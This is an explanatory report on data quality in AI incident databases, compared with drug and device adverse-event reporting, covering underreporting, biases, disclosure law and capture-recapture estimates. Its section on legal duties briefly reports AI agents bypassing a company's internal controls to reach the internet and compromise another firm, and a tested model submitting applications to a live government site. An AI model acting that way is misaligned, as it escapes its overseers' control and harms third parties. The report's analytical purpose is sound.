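# Data quality in AI incident and vulnerability databases, and what drug safety reporting teaches

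## How reports about drugs and AI systems become database records

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines after they are in use. Much of it relies on spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors and companies send in when they suspect that a product hurt someone. The World Health Organization (WHO) has pooled such reports from its member countries since 1968, according to the resource profile *VigiBase*, and the largest collections now hold tens of millions. AI incident databases are a much newer attempt at the same kind of record. They collect events in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match or a fraud that used a cloned voice. A third kind of database, used in computer security, lists software weaknesses whether or not they have harmed anyone.

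People cite these databases to argue that harms are rising, that one product is worse than another, or that a rule is working. Drug and device regulators have had decades to learn how such arguments go wrong, but researchers know much less about the AI databases. This section traces how a report becomes a record, because different errors enter at different steps.

A report is one submission or article describing an event. In drug safety, a case is one adverse event in one patient at one time, and several reports can describe the same case. The closest AI equivalent of a case is an incident, though databases differ in how they separate one incident from the next. A hazard is a circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly cause an incident but has not yet done so.

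### One drug report

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman in Ohio starts taking a blood-pressure tablet, and nine days later her lips and tongue swell. The emergency doctor who treats her suspects the tablet, although she also ate shellfish the night before. The doctor sends a report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. The woman later rings the manufacturer's helpline to complain. The company must by law pass her complaint on to the FDA, so one case produces two reports.

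Each report is a form with fields for the suspected drug, any other drugs, the reason for taking them, the event, the delay before it began, the outcome, and the patient's age and sex, plus a free-text account. A coder at the company or the agency then turns the free text into standard terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, the vocabulary that the FDA uses for adverse events and medication errors. The woman's "my face blew up" may be coded as facial swelling, while the doctor's "angioedema" has its own term. Unless a person or an algorithm notices that the two forms describe one patient, the database holds two records of the same reaction under different terms. The FDA publishes the coded record with the names removed, and a copy may also go to the WHO's database.

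### The drug and device collections

That global database is VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains for the WHO. National agencies in more than 160 countries send it reports. The main US collection for medicines has long been the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, compared these three and a smaller Japanese database as they stood at the end of 2025. The collections overlap heavily. After removing duplicates, they found that VigiBase contained 54.7% of the reports in FAERS and 56.5% of those in VAERS, so adding the totals together counts about 12 million reports twice.

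In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform intended to replace seven databases that together processed about 6 million reports a year. AEMS replaced FAERS immediately and publishes reports in real time, whereas FAERS published them quarterly. It also displays VAERS data, but according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the VAERS website and reporting rules did not change.

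Within weeks, *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) had analysed more than 32 million reports from the new system. FAERS had held 26.3 million three months earlier. At 6 million reports a year across all products, new reports can explain only a small part of that gap. Most of it must come from the wider scope of AEMS or from a different way of counting. Reading the two totals as one series would therefore falsely suggest a surge in drug harm.

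Reports about medical devices go into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). The FDA planned to move MAUDE into AEMS by the end of May 2026, but in August The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still described it as a database with monthly updates. MAUDE receives over two million reports a year. FDA's *MDR Data Files* explains that each source reporting an event gets a separate record, so MAUDE counts differ from case counts. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a voluntary reporter all report one broken pump, MAUDE holds four records.

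### One AI incident

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a man in Leeds to double the dose of his heart medicine. He does so and spends three days in hospital. His doctor has no AI regulator to write to, and the pharmacy chain has little reason to publicise what happened. The man's daughter calls a local newspaper, which runs the story, and two national outlets repeat it.

From here the event can reach a public database by two different routes. The first leads to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a catalogue run by a non-profit organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. A reader submits a link, or an editor comes across the story. The editor decides whether the event meets the definition of an incident. If it does, the editor gives it a number and a cautious title, and attaches the three articles to it as reports. Other annotators may later classify the incident by type of harm or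 technical cause, but only a minority of incidents are classified. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports, in which 214 incidents were classified under the database's main harm taxonomy and 188 under its taxonomy of technical failures.

The second route is automated and leads to the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model removes groups that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents,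 hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label in a group overrides the group's original one. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write the title, the summary and fields such as severity and country. Finally, the system checks for an existing entry on the same event. No human editor takes part in these steps, and the OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

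Had the newspaper turned the story down, neither database would have an entry.

### The AI collections and what they count

AIID treats an event as an incident if someone alleges that it harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment, and an AI system is implicated. One of its earliest entries, about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, is an example of near harm. AIID classifies harm that hasn't yet happened or been detected separately as "issues", a category the editors intend to align with the OECD's "hazards".

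Under the OECD's definition, an event is an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. If such harm is only a plausible result, the event is a hazard. If the daughter in Leeds had caught the chatbot's mistake before her father swallowed anything, AIID could still list the event as an incident, but it would be a hazard under AIM's definitions.

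In practice, the hazard class is broad. Entries dated 1 December 2026 on the front page of OECD's *AIM* include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligence could wipe up to $500 trillion off asset values, a credit-rating agency's stress test that led to no downgrades, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Drug safety databases would exclude such entries because a case needs a patient. MAUDE accepts malfunctions that injured nobody, but those malfunctions have occurred. Any AIM total that does not separate incidents from hazards therefore counts forecasts together with injuries.

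The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository uses its own methods to index much the same public reporting as AIID and AIM. Other projects cover a single subject, such as political deepfakes or litigation.

Vulnerability catalogues record flaws, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which the MITRE Corporation runs, gives each reported software weakness one identifier, so that researchers, companies and governments know they mean the same flaw. Others may then add details such as a severity score. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) applies the idea to AI systems. If a security researcher found that a hidden instruction could make the pharmacy's chatbot recommend any dose, that flaw could have a record years before anyone got hurt. CVE also inspired AIID, but AIID assigns its identifiers to events,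 and a count of flaws cannot be used as a count of events.

| Collection | What feeds it | What one entry describes | Size | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | National drug-safety agencies | A suspected reaction in a patient | 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025; 39.5 million without duplicates | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| FAERS, now part of AEMS | Companies, patients, clinicians | The same | 26.3 million; 20.3 million without duplicates | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
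| VAERS | The same groups, for vaccines | The same | 2.7 million; 2.3 million without duplicates | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| MAUDE | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals, volunteers | One source's account of a device event | 25.0 million records in mid-2026 | FDA |
| AIID | Press and other public documents, chosen by editors | An incident, with its reports attached | Highest incident number 1697 in September 2026 (an identifier, not a count) | AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* |
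| AIM | News articles, sorted by language models | An incident or a hazard | About 19,533 on 2 December 2026 | OECD |

MAUDE receives more reports in four days than AIM holds in total, though AIM is growing steadily. AIM's methodology gives two figures for daily intake, around 10 and an average of 30. The counter on the OECD page fits the higher figure. It showed about 18,935 entries on 12 November, and the count rose by 598 in twenty days, or about 30 a day.

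### Who has to report

Who reports, and why, matters more than scale. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists what the designers of an adverse event reporting system have to decide: which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may submit it, by when, who can see it, and what penalties or protections apply.

US law requires a medical device manufacturer to report when it learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Patients and clinicians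 may report voluntarily. Drug makers have similar legal duties.

Most public AI databases have no comparable source of reports. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* states that no compulsory reporting exists for intelligent systems, and that the collection should be treated as representative of "public incidents" only. The EU AI Act and a California law, SB 53, require companies to report some of the most serious incidents to the authorities. But McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that the infrastructure for collecting and sharing such data at scale does not yet exist. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and open a path to federal reporting.

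Sean McGregor founded AIID, and that June note partly assesses its first eight years. The plan had been for companies and governments to keep their own incident collections and share them. This has not happened on the scale McGregor hoped for, mainly because a company's record of harm its product caused could become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor now advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, where the politics are easier, and says that AIID will continue either way. Funding is a concern. In January, AI Incident Database's *Funding the AIID* reported more than 400,000 active users in 2025, asked for sustaining funds in addition to project grants, and announced a one-year trial partnership with a few AI safety and compliance organisations. The editors have still been adding incidents faster. They had reached incident 1470 by the end of April 2026 and 1697 by late September,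 about 48 a month, compared with 36 a month from February to April.

### A report is a suspicion

The doctor in Ohio did not establish that the tablet caused the swelling, and the form did not require it. The FDA warns users of its public dashboard that a report reflects only the reporter's observations and opinions, that nobody has confirmed its contents, and that the underlying disease or another drug may have caused the reaction. Even a field that seems factual can depend on the reporter's opinion. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a device report containing the word "death" in its text may not count as a death unless the reporter thinks the device was or may have been a factor.

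AI incident records have the same weakness and one of their own. Many AIID entries rest on a lawsuit, an arrest or one person's account, so their titles rightly make frequent use of "reportedly" and "allegedly". AIM's labels are less cautious. When parents in eight US states sued Google over its Gemini tools in schools, AIM recorded the suit as an incident. Its machine-written explanation was that the suit described "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)", although a court would mostly have to decide whether the alleged harm had occurred.

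A weakness peculiar to AI incident reports is that it may be unclear whether an AI system was involved. Someone reporting a drug reaction can usually read the drug's name on the box. But people who report a doctored video of a cardiologist selling a miracle cream often cannot tell whether a generative model produced it, so AIID's editors frequently write "purportedly AI-generated".

A reporter who has read the court filing and called the hospital may have checked an incident more thoroughly than anyone checks a consumer's report. But this checking doesn't help a database capture the events that editors choose not to cover.

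### What a raw count mixes

Suppose that every report is true and no event appears twice. The number of reports about a product still depends on three quantities multiplied together:

reports = amount of use × chance of harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

If a million people take drug A, which harms 1 in 10,000 of them, and 100,000 people take drug B, which harms 1 in 2,000, then A harms 100 people and B harms 50. If a tenth of these harms are reported, A has ten reports and B has five, although B is five times as dangerous. Suppose a television programme about B then raises its reported share to 40%. B's count rises from five to 20, twice as many as A's, although neither drug has changed. A reader cannot tell from the count alone whether the risk, the amount of use or the reported share has changed. Separating them requires data on exposure (the amount of use) and an estimate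 of the reported share, and the database contains neither.

For this reason, the FDA says that device reports should not be used to estimate rates of adverse events, track those rates over time, or compare devices. People use AI incident counts for similar purposes.

The number and type of reports in a database depend on usage, publicity and reporting practices as well as on harm. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 57.8% of all VAERS reports concern a COVID-19 vaccine. Hundreds of millions of doses given in a short time, under intense public attention, would have produced a very large number of reports at almost any true rate of harm. In FAERS the share is only 0.3%, because US rules send vaccine reports to VAERS instead. When COVID-19 vaccines are excluded, consumers supply 53.4% of the FAERS reports that name a type of reporter, compared with 7.4% of the Japanese ones. Panajotovikj and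 Mestres attribute such differences to the reporting systems, not to the safety of medicines in either country.

Reports reach the AI databases through an extra step, because a journalist has to cover the event and then an editor or a program has to pick up the coverage. Atherton (2026) describes the second step in *AI Incident Roundup*. AIID added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and during those months Atherton, one of its editors, was searching news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe for events that the database had missed. The largest group of additions was 22 scams and consumer frauds that used synthetic media. At least nine of those came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and seven of the nine dated from 2023 or 2024. A chart of entries by date of addition would show Balkan deepfake fraud rising sharply in the spring of 2026. A chart by date of event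 would put the frauds in the right years, but it would still show more of them in the Balkans than in any region searched less thoroughly.

AIM has no editors choosing where to search, but its counts depend on news coverage. OECD's *AI Incidents* describes an exponential increase in incidents, but says that those in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the whole. In December 2026, the monitor's front page said that incidents had gone down as a share of all AI news. Both statements can be true, because coverage of AI in general may have grown faster. Neither gives the number of harms per use of an AI system, since the volume of news about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

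## Events that never reach the database

A database cannot show what share of harms goes unreported, because it contains only the reported ones. To estimate that share, researchers have to count the events some other way and then check how many appear in the database.

Researchers usually measure the underreporting of drug reactions through intensive monitoring. For example, a team might follow every patient on a hospital's wards for six months, read the notes, check the blood tests and find 200 drug reactions. If the team then finds only 12 of those reactions in the national reporting system, the underreporting rate is (200 − 12) ÷ 200, or 94%.

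Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, calculated a median under-reporting rate of 94% across 37 studies from 12 countries. The middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%, which means that reporting systems received between two and 18 reports for every 100 reactions. An analyst who multiplies a count by 17, the correction that the median implies, could therefore be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

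Serious reactions often go unreported too. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. The rate was 85% in 19 studies that each looked for one serious reaction to one drug. According to the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin peels away as if burned, over six years, and its reporting programme received reports of only 4% of them. Staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions, but a hospital that studies its own reporting may well be better at it than most.

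The 94% figure may overstate the loss of useful information, because intensive monitoring finds many mild and familiar reactions that few doctors would think worth reporting. But monitoring also misses some reactions, so the figure could also be too low. The review is also twenty years old, and Hazell and Shakir listed internet reporting and direct patient reporting among the changes whose effects were not yet known.

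Sometimes the patients monitored in a study are not the people whose reports reach the database. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by comparing rates for two kinds of eye drops. It compares spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in an active study. This method requires sales figures, and the public rarely has equivalent figures for an AI system.

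### Why the gap is uneven

The share of reports lost varies between products, because reporting depends on what people know and what they think is worth their time. Counts can therefore rank products incorrectly, which would not happen if every product lost the same 94% of its reports. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review that found a strong link between underreporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) covers the same question for patients.

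People seem more likely to report problems with new products. Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, recorded the reports from two groups of doctors in northern Portugal before any training. Reactions to new drugs made up about half of one group's reports and a third of the other's. New drugs presumably make up a much smaller share of prescriptions. Unless new drugs are also far more dangerous, a doctor is more likely to report a reaction to a new drug than the same reaction to an old one.

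Publicity can also prompt reports. A patient who hears on the news that a tablet causes swelling may connect it with last month's swollen lip and call the helpline. Publicity probably contributed to the COVID-19 vaccines' large share of VAERS reports.

A manufacturer's legal duty to pass on complaints applies only after somebody has complained. It therefore helps most with products whose users know whom to contact, and does not help when neither patient nor doctor connects a reaction with the drug.

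News coverage is the source of AI incident records, and it also draws further attention to incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from early 2026, when the AI Incident Database published a blog post claiming that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline described the post as a study and the fraud as industrial in scale. Readers of such a story are probably quicker to notice the next deepfake fraud and submit it to the database.

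Abraham and colleagues tried to remove this effect from AIID's 296 deepfake incidents. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. They adjusted it for Google searches for "deepfake" and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted count began rising in March 2022. Because the adjustment removes the effects of publicity and the spread of the tools together, it does not show how much publicity contributed. GitHub popularity is also a crude measure of how many people make deepfakes.

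### Teaching doctors to report

If doctors fail to report out of ignorance or indifference, teaching them might increase reporting. Several research groups have tested this in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals or districts to the teaching or to a comparison group. Assigning doctors individually would work badly, because those who were taught would talk to colleagues in the comparison group.

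Figueiras and colleagues ran the best-known trial, covering all the national health service's doctors in northern Portugal. They assigned 1,388 doctors to one-hour visits, tailored to knowledge gaps found in an earlier study, and compared them with 5,063 others. Four years later, *Workshop- and Telephone-Based Interventions to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Herdeiro, Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues, 2012) tested two apparently cheaper methods in the same region. At the workshop, doctors heard a real case and filled in the report form for it. By telephone, an interviewer asked doctors whether they had ever suspected a reaction, what made reporting difficult and whether they thought it mattered. *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2015) then tested group sessions and printed material in north-western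 Spain.

| Trial | Method | Doctors assigned to it | Reporting rate relative to comparison group | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figueiras and colleagues | One-hour visits | 1,388 | 10.2 times | Strongest in months 1–4; still significant for 12 months |
| Herdeiro and colleagues | Workshops | 438 | 4.0 times over 20 months | More than a year |
| Herdeiro and colleagues | Telephone interviews | 1,034 | 1.02 times over 20 months | First 4 months only |
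| Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues | Group sessions and printed material | 2,120 | 2.3 times in months 1–4 | 1.04 times in months 5–8 |

The tenfold rise in the first trial started from a very low rate. Before the visits, the doctors who were to receive them sent 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctor-years, or about one report per doctor every 130 years. If they had been reporting 6% of the reactions they saw, the international median, each doctor would have seen a reaction only once every eight years. That is hard to believe, so they probably reported a far smaller share, and even ten times as many reports would have left out most reactions.

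Reports in which the drug was a likely cause rose almost ninefold, and reports of serious reactions rose sixfold, so the increase does not seem to have come from minor or doubtful reports. The estimates are imprecise, however, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 27.5 times for the overall rise.

Herdeiro and colleagues give a much narrower interval for the workshops, 3.86 to 4.08, which looks too narrow. At the reporting rates of the earlier trial, 438 doctors would send only a few dozen reports in 20 months even after a fourfold rise, too few to estimate a ratio to within 3%. That reporting increased is more believable than the precision of the estimate. Only 200 of the 1,472 doctors assigned to either method took part, but the analysis counted all 1,472, so the effect on those who attended a workshop may have been larger.

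In Spain the gain disappeared within the year. The taught group's reporting rate rose from 28.1 reports per 1,000 doctor-years to 51.7 in the first four months, then fell to 27.4. Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the effect was modest because these doctors already reported fairly often. Their starting rate was nearly four times that of the doctors whom Figueiras and colleagues visited.

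Many other trials are less informative because they measured what people knew or said instead of what they reported. The systematic review *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* includes an Israeli trial in which doctors and nurses received five months of lectures, posters and staff visits. Their scores on a questionnaire about reporting were not statistically significantly better than those of colleagues who had received nothing. Trials with Saudi pharmacists and Iranian nurses compared knowledge test scores.

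So teaching can increase reporting, but the effect fades unless the teaching is repeated. Automatic reporting from health records avoids this problem but introduces other errors. Every successful campaign also causes a temporary rise in reports that doesn't reflect a change in drug safety, as happened in northern Portugal in 2004.

AI incident databases have no comparable profession to teach. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions to AIID, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%). A few contributors joining or leaving could therefore change the totals noticeably. Most contributors submit incidents they come across in articles rather than searching for them.

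### Six places where an AI incident can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public AI database as a funnel with six filters. The case of the man in Leeds whose pharmacy chatbot told him to double his heart medicine would have to pass through all six.

*Detection* comes first, because someone must be able to notice the harm. A three-day hospital stay is hard to miss, but a person denied a loan by a faulty credit model may see only a rejection letter, with no sign of the error.

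The next step is *attribution*, in which someone must recognise the harm as a failure of an AI system. If the man does not mention the chatbot, the hospital will treat him for an accidental overdose without investigating further.

The third filter is *recording*. Someone has to make a record of the event, and the record has to survive. In this example, the record might be the chat log, which the man could delete or the pharmacy chain could clear after thirty days.

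At the stage of *disclosure and reporting*, the record must reach a person who will pass it on, in this case the man's daughter.

*Capture* means that a database picks up the report. A story that runs only in Welsh or Punjabi has a poorer chance.

Finally, the event must fall within scope. Downloading only AIM's incidents, for instance, leaves out the near misses that AIM classes as hazards.

An event must pass every filter to reach the database, so the chances multiply. Suppose a spectacular kind of failure has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters. About 26% of such events reach the database. If a quieter kind of failure has a 40% chance at each filter, only about 0.4% do. Halving the chance at each filter makes the quieter failure 64 times less likely to be recorded, so judging by the database, it would seem to hardly ever happen.

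Mengesha and colleagues rank events by how likely they are to get through the six stages, though they give no percentages. If a chatbot in the United States produces something shocking that goes viral and draws a statement from the chatbot's maker, the event is very likely to get through. Bias cases that people pursue through the courts have a middling chance, as do incidents that officials suppress for reasons of national security. The least likely example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. The ranking is based on reasoning rather than measurement, but it is consistent with how the databases collect their material.

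In one of their case studies, Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated how many conversations a year involved chatbots encouraging American users towards suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. They took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, scaled this up to all American chatbot users, and multiplied it by the share of poor responses they inferred from OpenAI's figures. This gave about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

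These totals are probably too high, because the calculation takes OpenAI's measure of response quality on deliberately difficult conversations and applies it to all conversations about suicide. Most of those conversations will not have ended in injury, so no one would expect a news story about each. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too large, there would still be tens of thousands of conversations, compared with a dozen database entries. A database built on news is the wrong way to measure harm that happens in private, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data instead.

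### Self-driving cars in California

California offers a rare chance to check a count based on press reports against one based on mandatory reporting. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report any collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and also report how many miles their vehicles drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these filings with AIID's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, which were described in 565 press reports.

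From January 2019 onwards, the state received between 1 and 22 collision reports a month. AIID had at most four incidents a month, and none in more than half of the months. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Slow reporting is unlikely to be the main cause of this. The average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days, but a few very late stories pull that average up, and the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days. To account for delay, they shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The best match, at two months, had a correlation of only 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant result. However, shifting a whole series cannot fully correct for delays that range from days to years.

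They also sorted each month into one of six phases, once with AIID's data and once with the state's. The phases run from no evidence of harm, through rapid growth, to harm that is rare and under control. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, which is close to no agreement beyond chance (0) and far from perfect agreement (1).

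An algorithm that searches for lasting shifts in a series found five in the state's data and three in AIID's press-based data, and only two of the dates coincided. The state's shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 had no match in AIID's data. Abraham and colleagues think these three probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company. The Cruise explanation fits only loosely, because the accident that took its cars off the road happened in October 2023, two months after the shift.

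Some of the disagreement arises because the two sources cover different events. AIID's series includes Tesla cars under human supervision and events outside California, while the state's files include collisions too minor for press coverage. Abraham and colleagues also compared monthly totals without matching individual collisions to incidents, so the study can't show what percentage of collisions AIID missed. The paper also counts 85 shared months, but its own dates span 74. Even with these caveats, the press-based series is a poor guide to how many collisions happen from month to month.

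Abraham and colleagues argue that an informed reader can get more out of AIID than an algorithm can. They read the incident reports, leaving out Tesla and events in other states, and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the turning points. This is a sensible way to use the database, but they already knew what had happened, so the exercise does not show that a panel of experts would have recognised these turning points at the time.

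### Where the legal duties begin

California's collision rule works because its threshold is low. The newer AI laws set theirs much higher. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) examined what American law would have required after the breach and found no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that has not yet caused concrete harm.

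California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

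Only the deception clause could cover the Hugging Face breach, unless the breach hurt someone or did enormous damage. Lawyers could argue at length over whether bypassing a control is deception and what the agents' task was when they bypassed it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, too late to apply to this case. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as similarly narrow, applying to a handful of developers and covering catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

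The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk and to general-purpose models it considers a systemic risk. A break-in at a software company might meet none of these tests if engineers can repair the damage in a few days. Thousands of small harms that are serious only when added together would not meet them either.

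Companies sometimes report more than they have to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one such filing under the EU Act. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in May and August a model it was testing had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's live website, after a practice copy of the form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and one of its officials began designing a process for doing so. The guidance that three federal agencies then published was voluntary. Such reports therefore still depend on a company's judgement and on political attention.

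Even full compliance with a reporting law might add nothing to the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU authorities have no mandate to combine the reports they receive or share them with the public, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure either. An incident can be reported to the authorities and still be missing from AIID and AIM until a journalist covers it.

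### What companies tell investors

Securities filings are an exception, because companies listed in the United States must publish them and can face liability for what they contain. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often AI incidents appear in these filings. They could link 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 to a US-listed company. For each of the 307, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months.

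The companies' filings identified four of the 307 incidents. They mentioned a legal consequence of three more without describing the incident, for a total of seven, or 2.3%. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general warnings about AI, and the warning fit both the technology and the harm in just 84 of those cases.

Much of this is explained by the law, which requires a company to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to someone else often isn't. The few incidents that companies did disclose tended to involve money or formal proceedings, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise. Severity seemed to matter less. Companies disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents, but with seven disclosures in all, a modest effect of severity would be easy to miss.

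Company size probably affects disclosure. The five companies with the most incidents had 254 of the 307 and disclosed three of them, or 1.2%. The other 16 companies disclosed four of 53, or 7.5%. A failure that would alarm a small firm's shareholders may have a negligible effect on the finances of Alphabet, which alone had 86 incidents. The numbers are too small to confirm that size explains the difference.

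Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, reached a similar result with a larger collection. They combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and matched 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after each event. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For half of the incidents, the company had never even warned of the type of risk involved. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information.

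In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned about in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet mentioned nothing of the kind in the filing before or the one after.

Both studies start from incidents the press had already covered, and both use AIID as a source, so their agreement is less striking than it looks. Neither measures how many incidents companies know about but the public does not. They do show that filings do little to fill gaps in the incident databases. A stricter duty to warn might not help much. Allmendinger and colleagues note that companies' cybersecurity warnings were once somewhat related to later breaches, but that this relationship weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to list such risks regardless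 of their exposure.

### Estimating what two databases both missed

Without a compulsory record to compare against, an analyst can try capture–recapture. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They net some, mark them, put them back and count the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists apply the same method to two lists of patients.

Suppose that one AI database holds 60 incidents of some kind, another holds 40, and 20 are in both. Together they contain 80 different incidents. The first database has found 20 of the second one's 40, which is half. If it finds half of all incidents, then its 60 must be half of the total:

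estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

By this reasoning, 40 incidents are missing from both databases.

The estimate assumes that the first database is as likely to find the incidents in the second as to find any others. That assumption fails when both draw on the same news reports, and Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably have substantially overlapping sources.

In a hypothetical case, 300 incidents happen and newspapers cover 120 of them. The first database records half of the covered incidents, or 60, and the second records a third, or 40. If the two selections are independent, about a third of the first database's 60 incidents will also be in the second, which gives the overlap of 20. The formula then returns 120, the number of incidents that newspapers covered. It misses the other 180, and would still return 120 if there were 1,800 of them.

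If an incident in the second database is *k* times as likely to be in the first as the average incident, the estimate equals the true total divided by *k*. In the example, the first database holds 50% of the second one's incidents but 20% of all incidents, so *k* is 2.5 and the estimate is 300 ÷ 2.5 = 120.

Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the analyst fails to recognise five of the 20 shared incidents because the two databases describe them differently, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 160. This is closer to the truth, but only because the matching error counteracts the earlier one.

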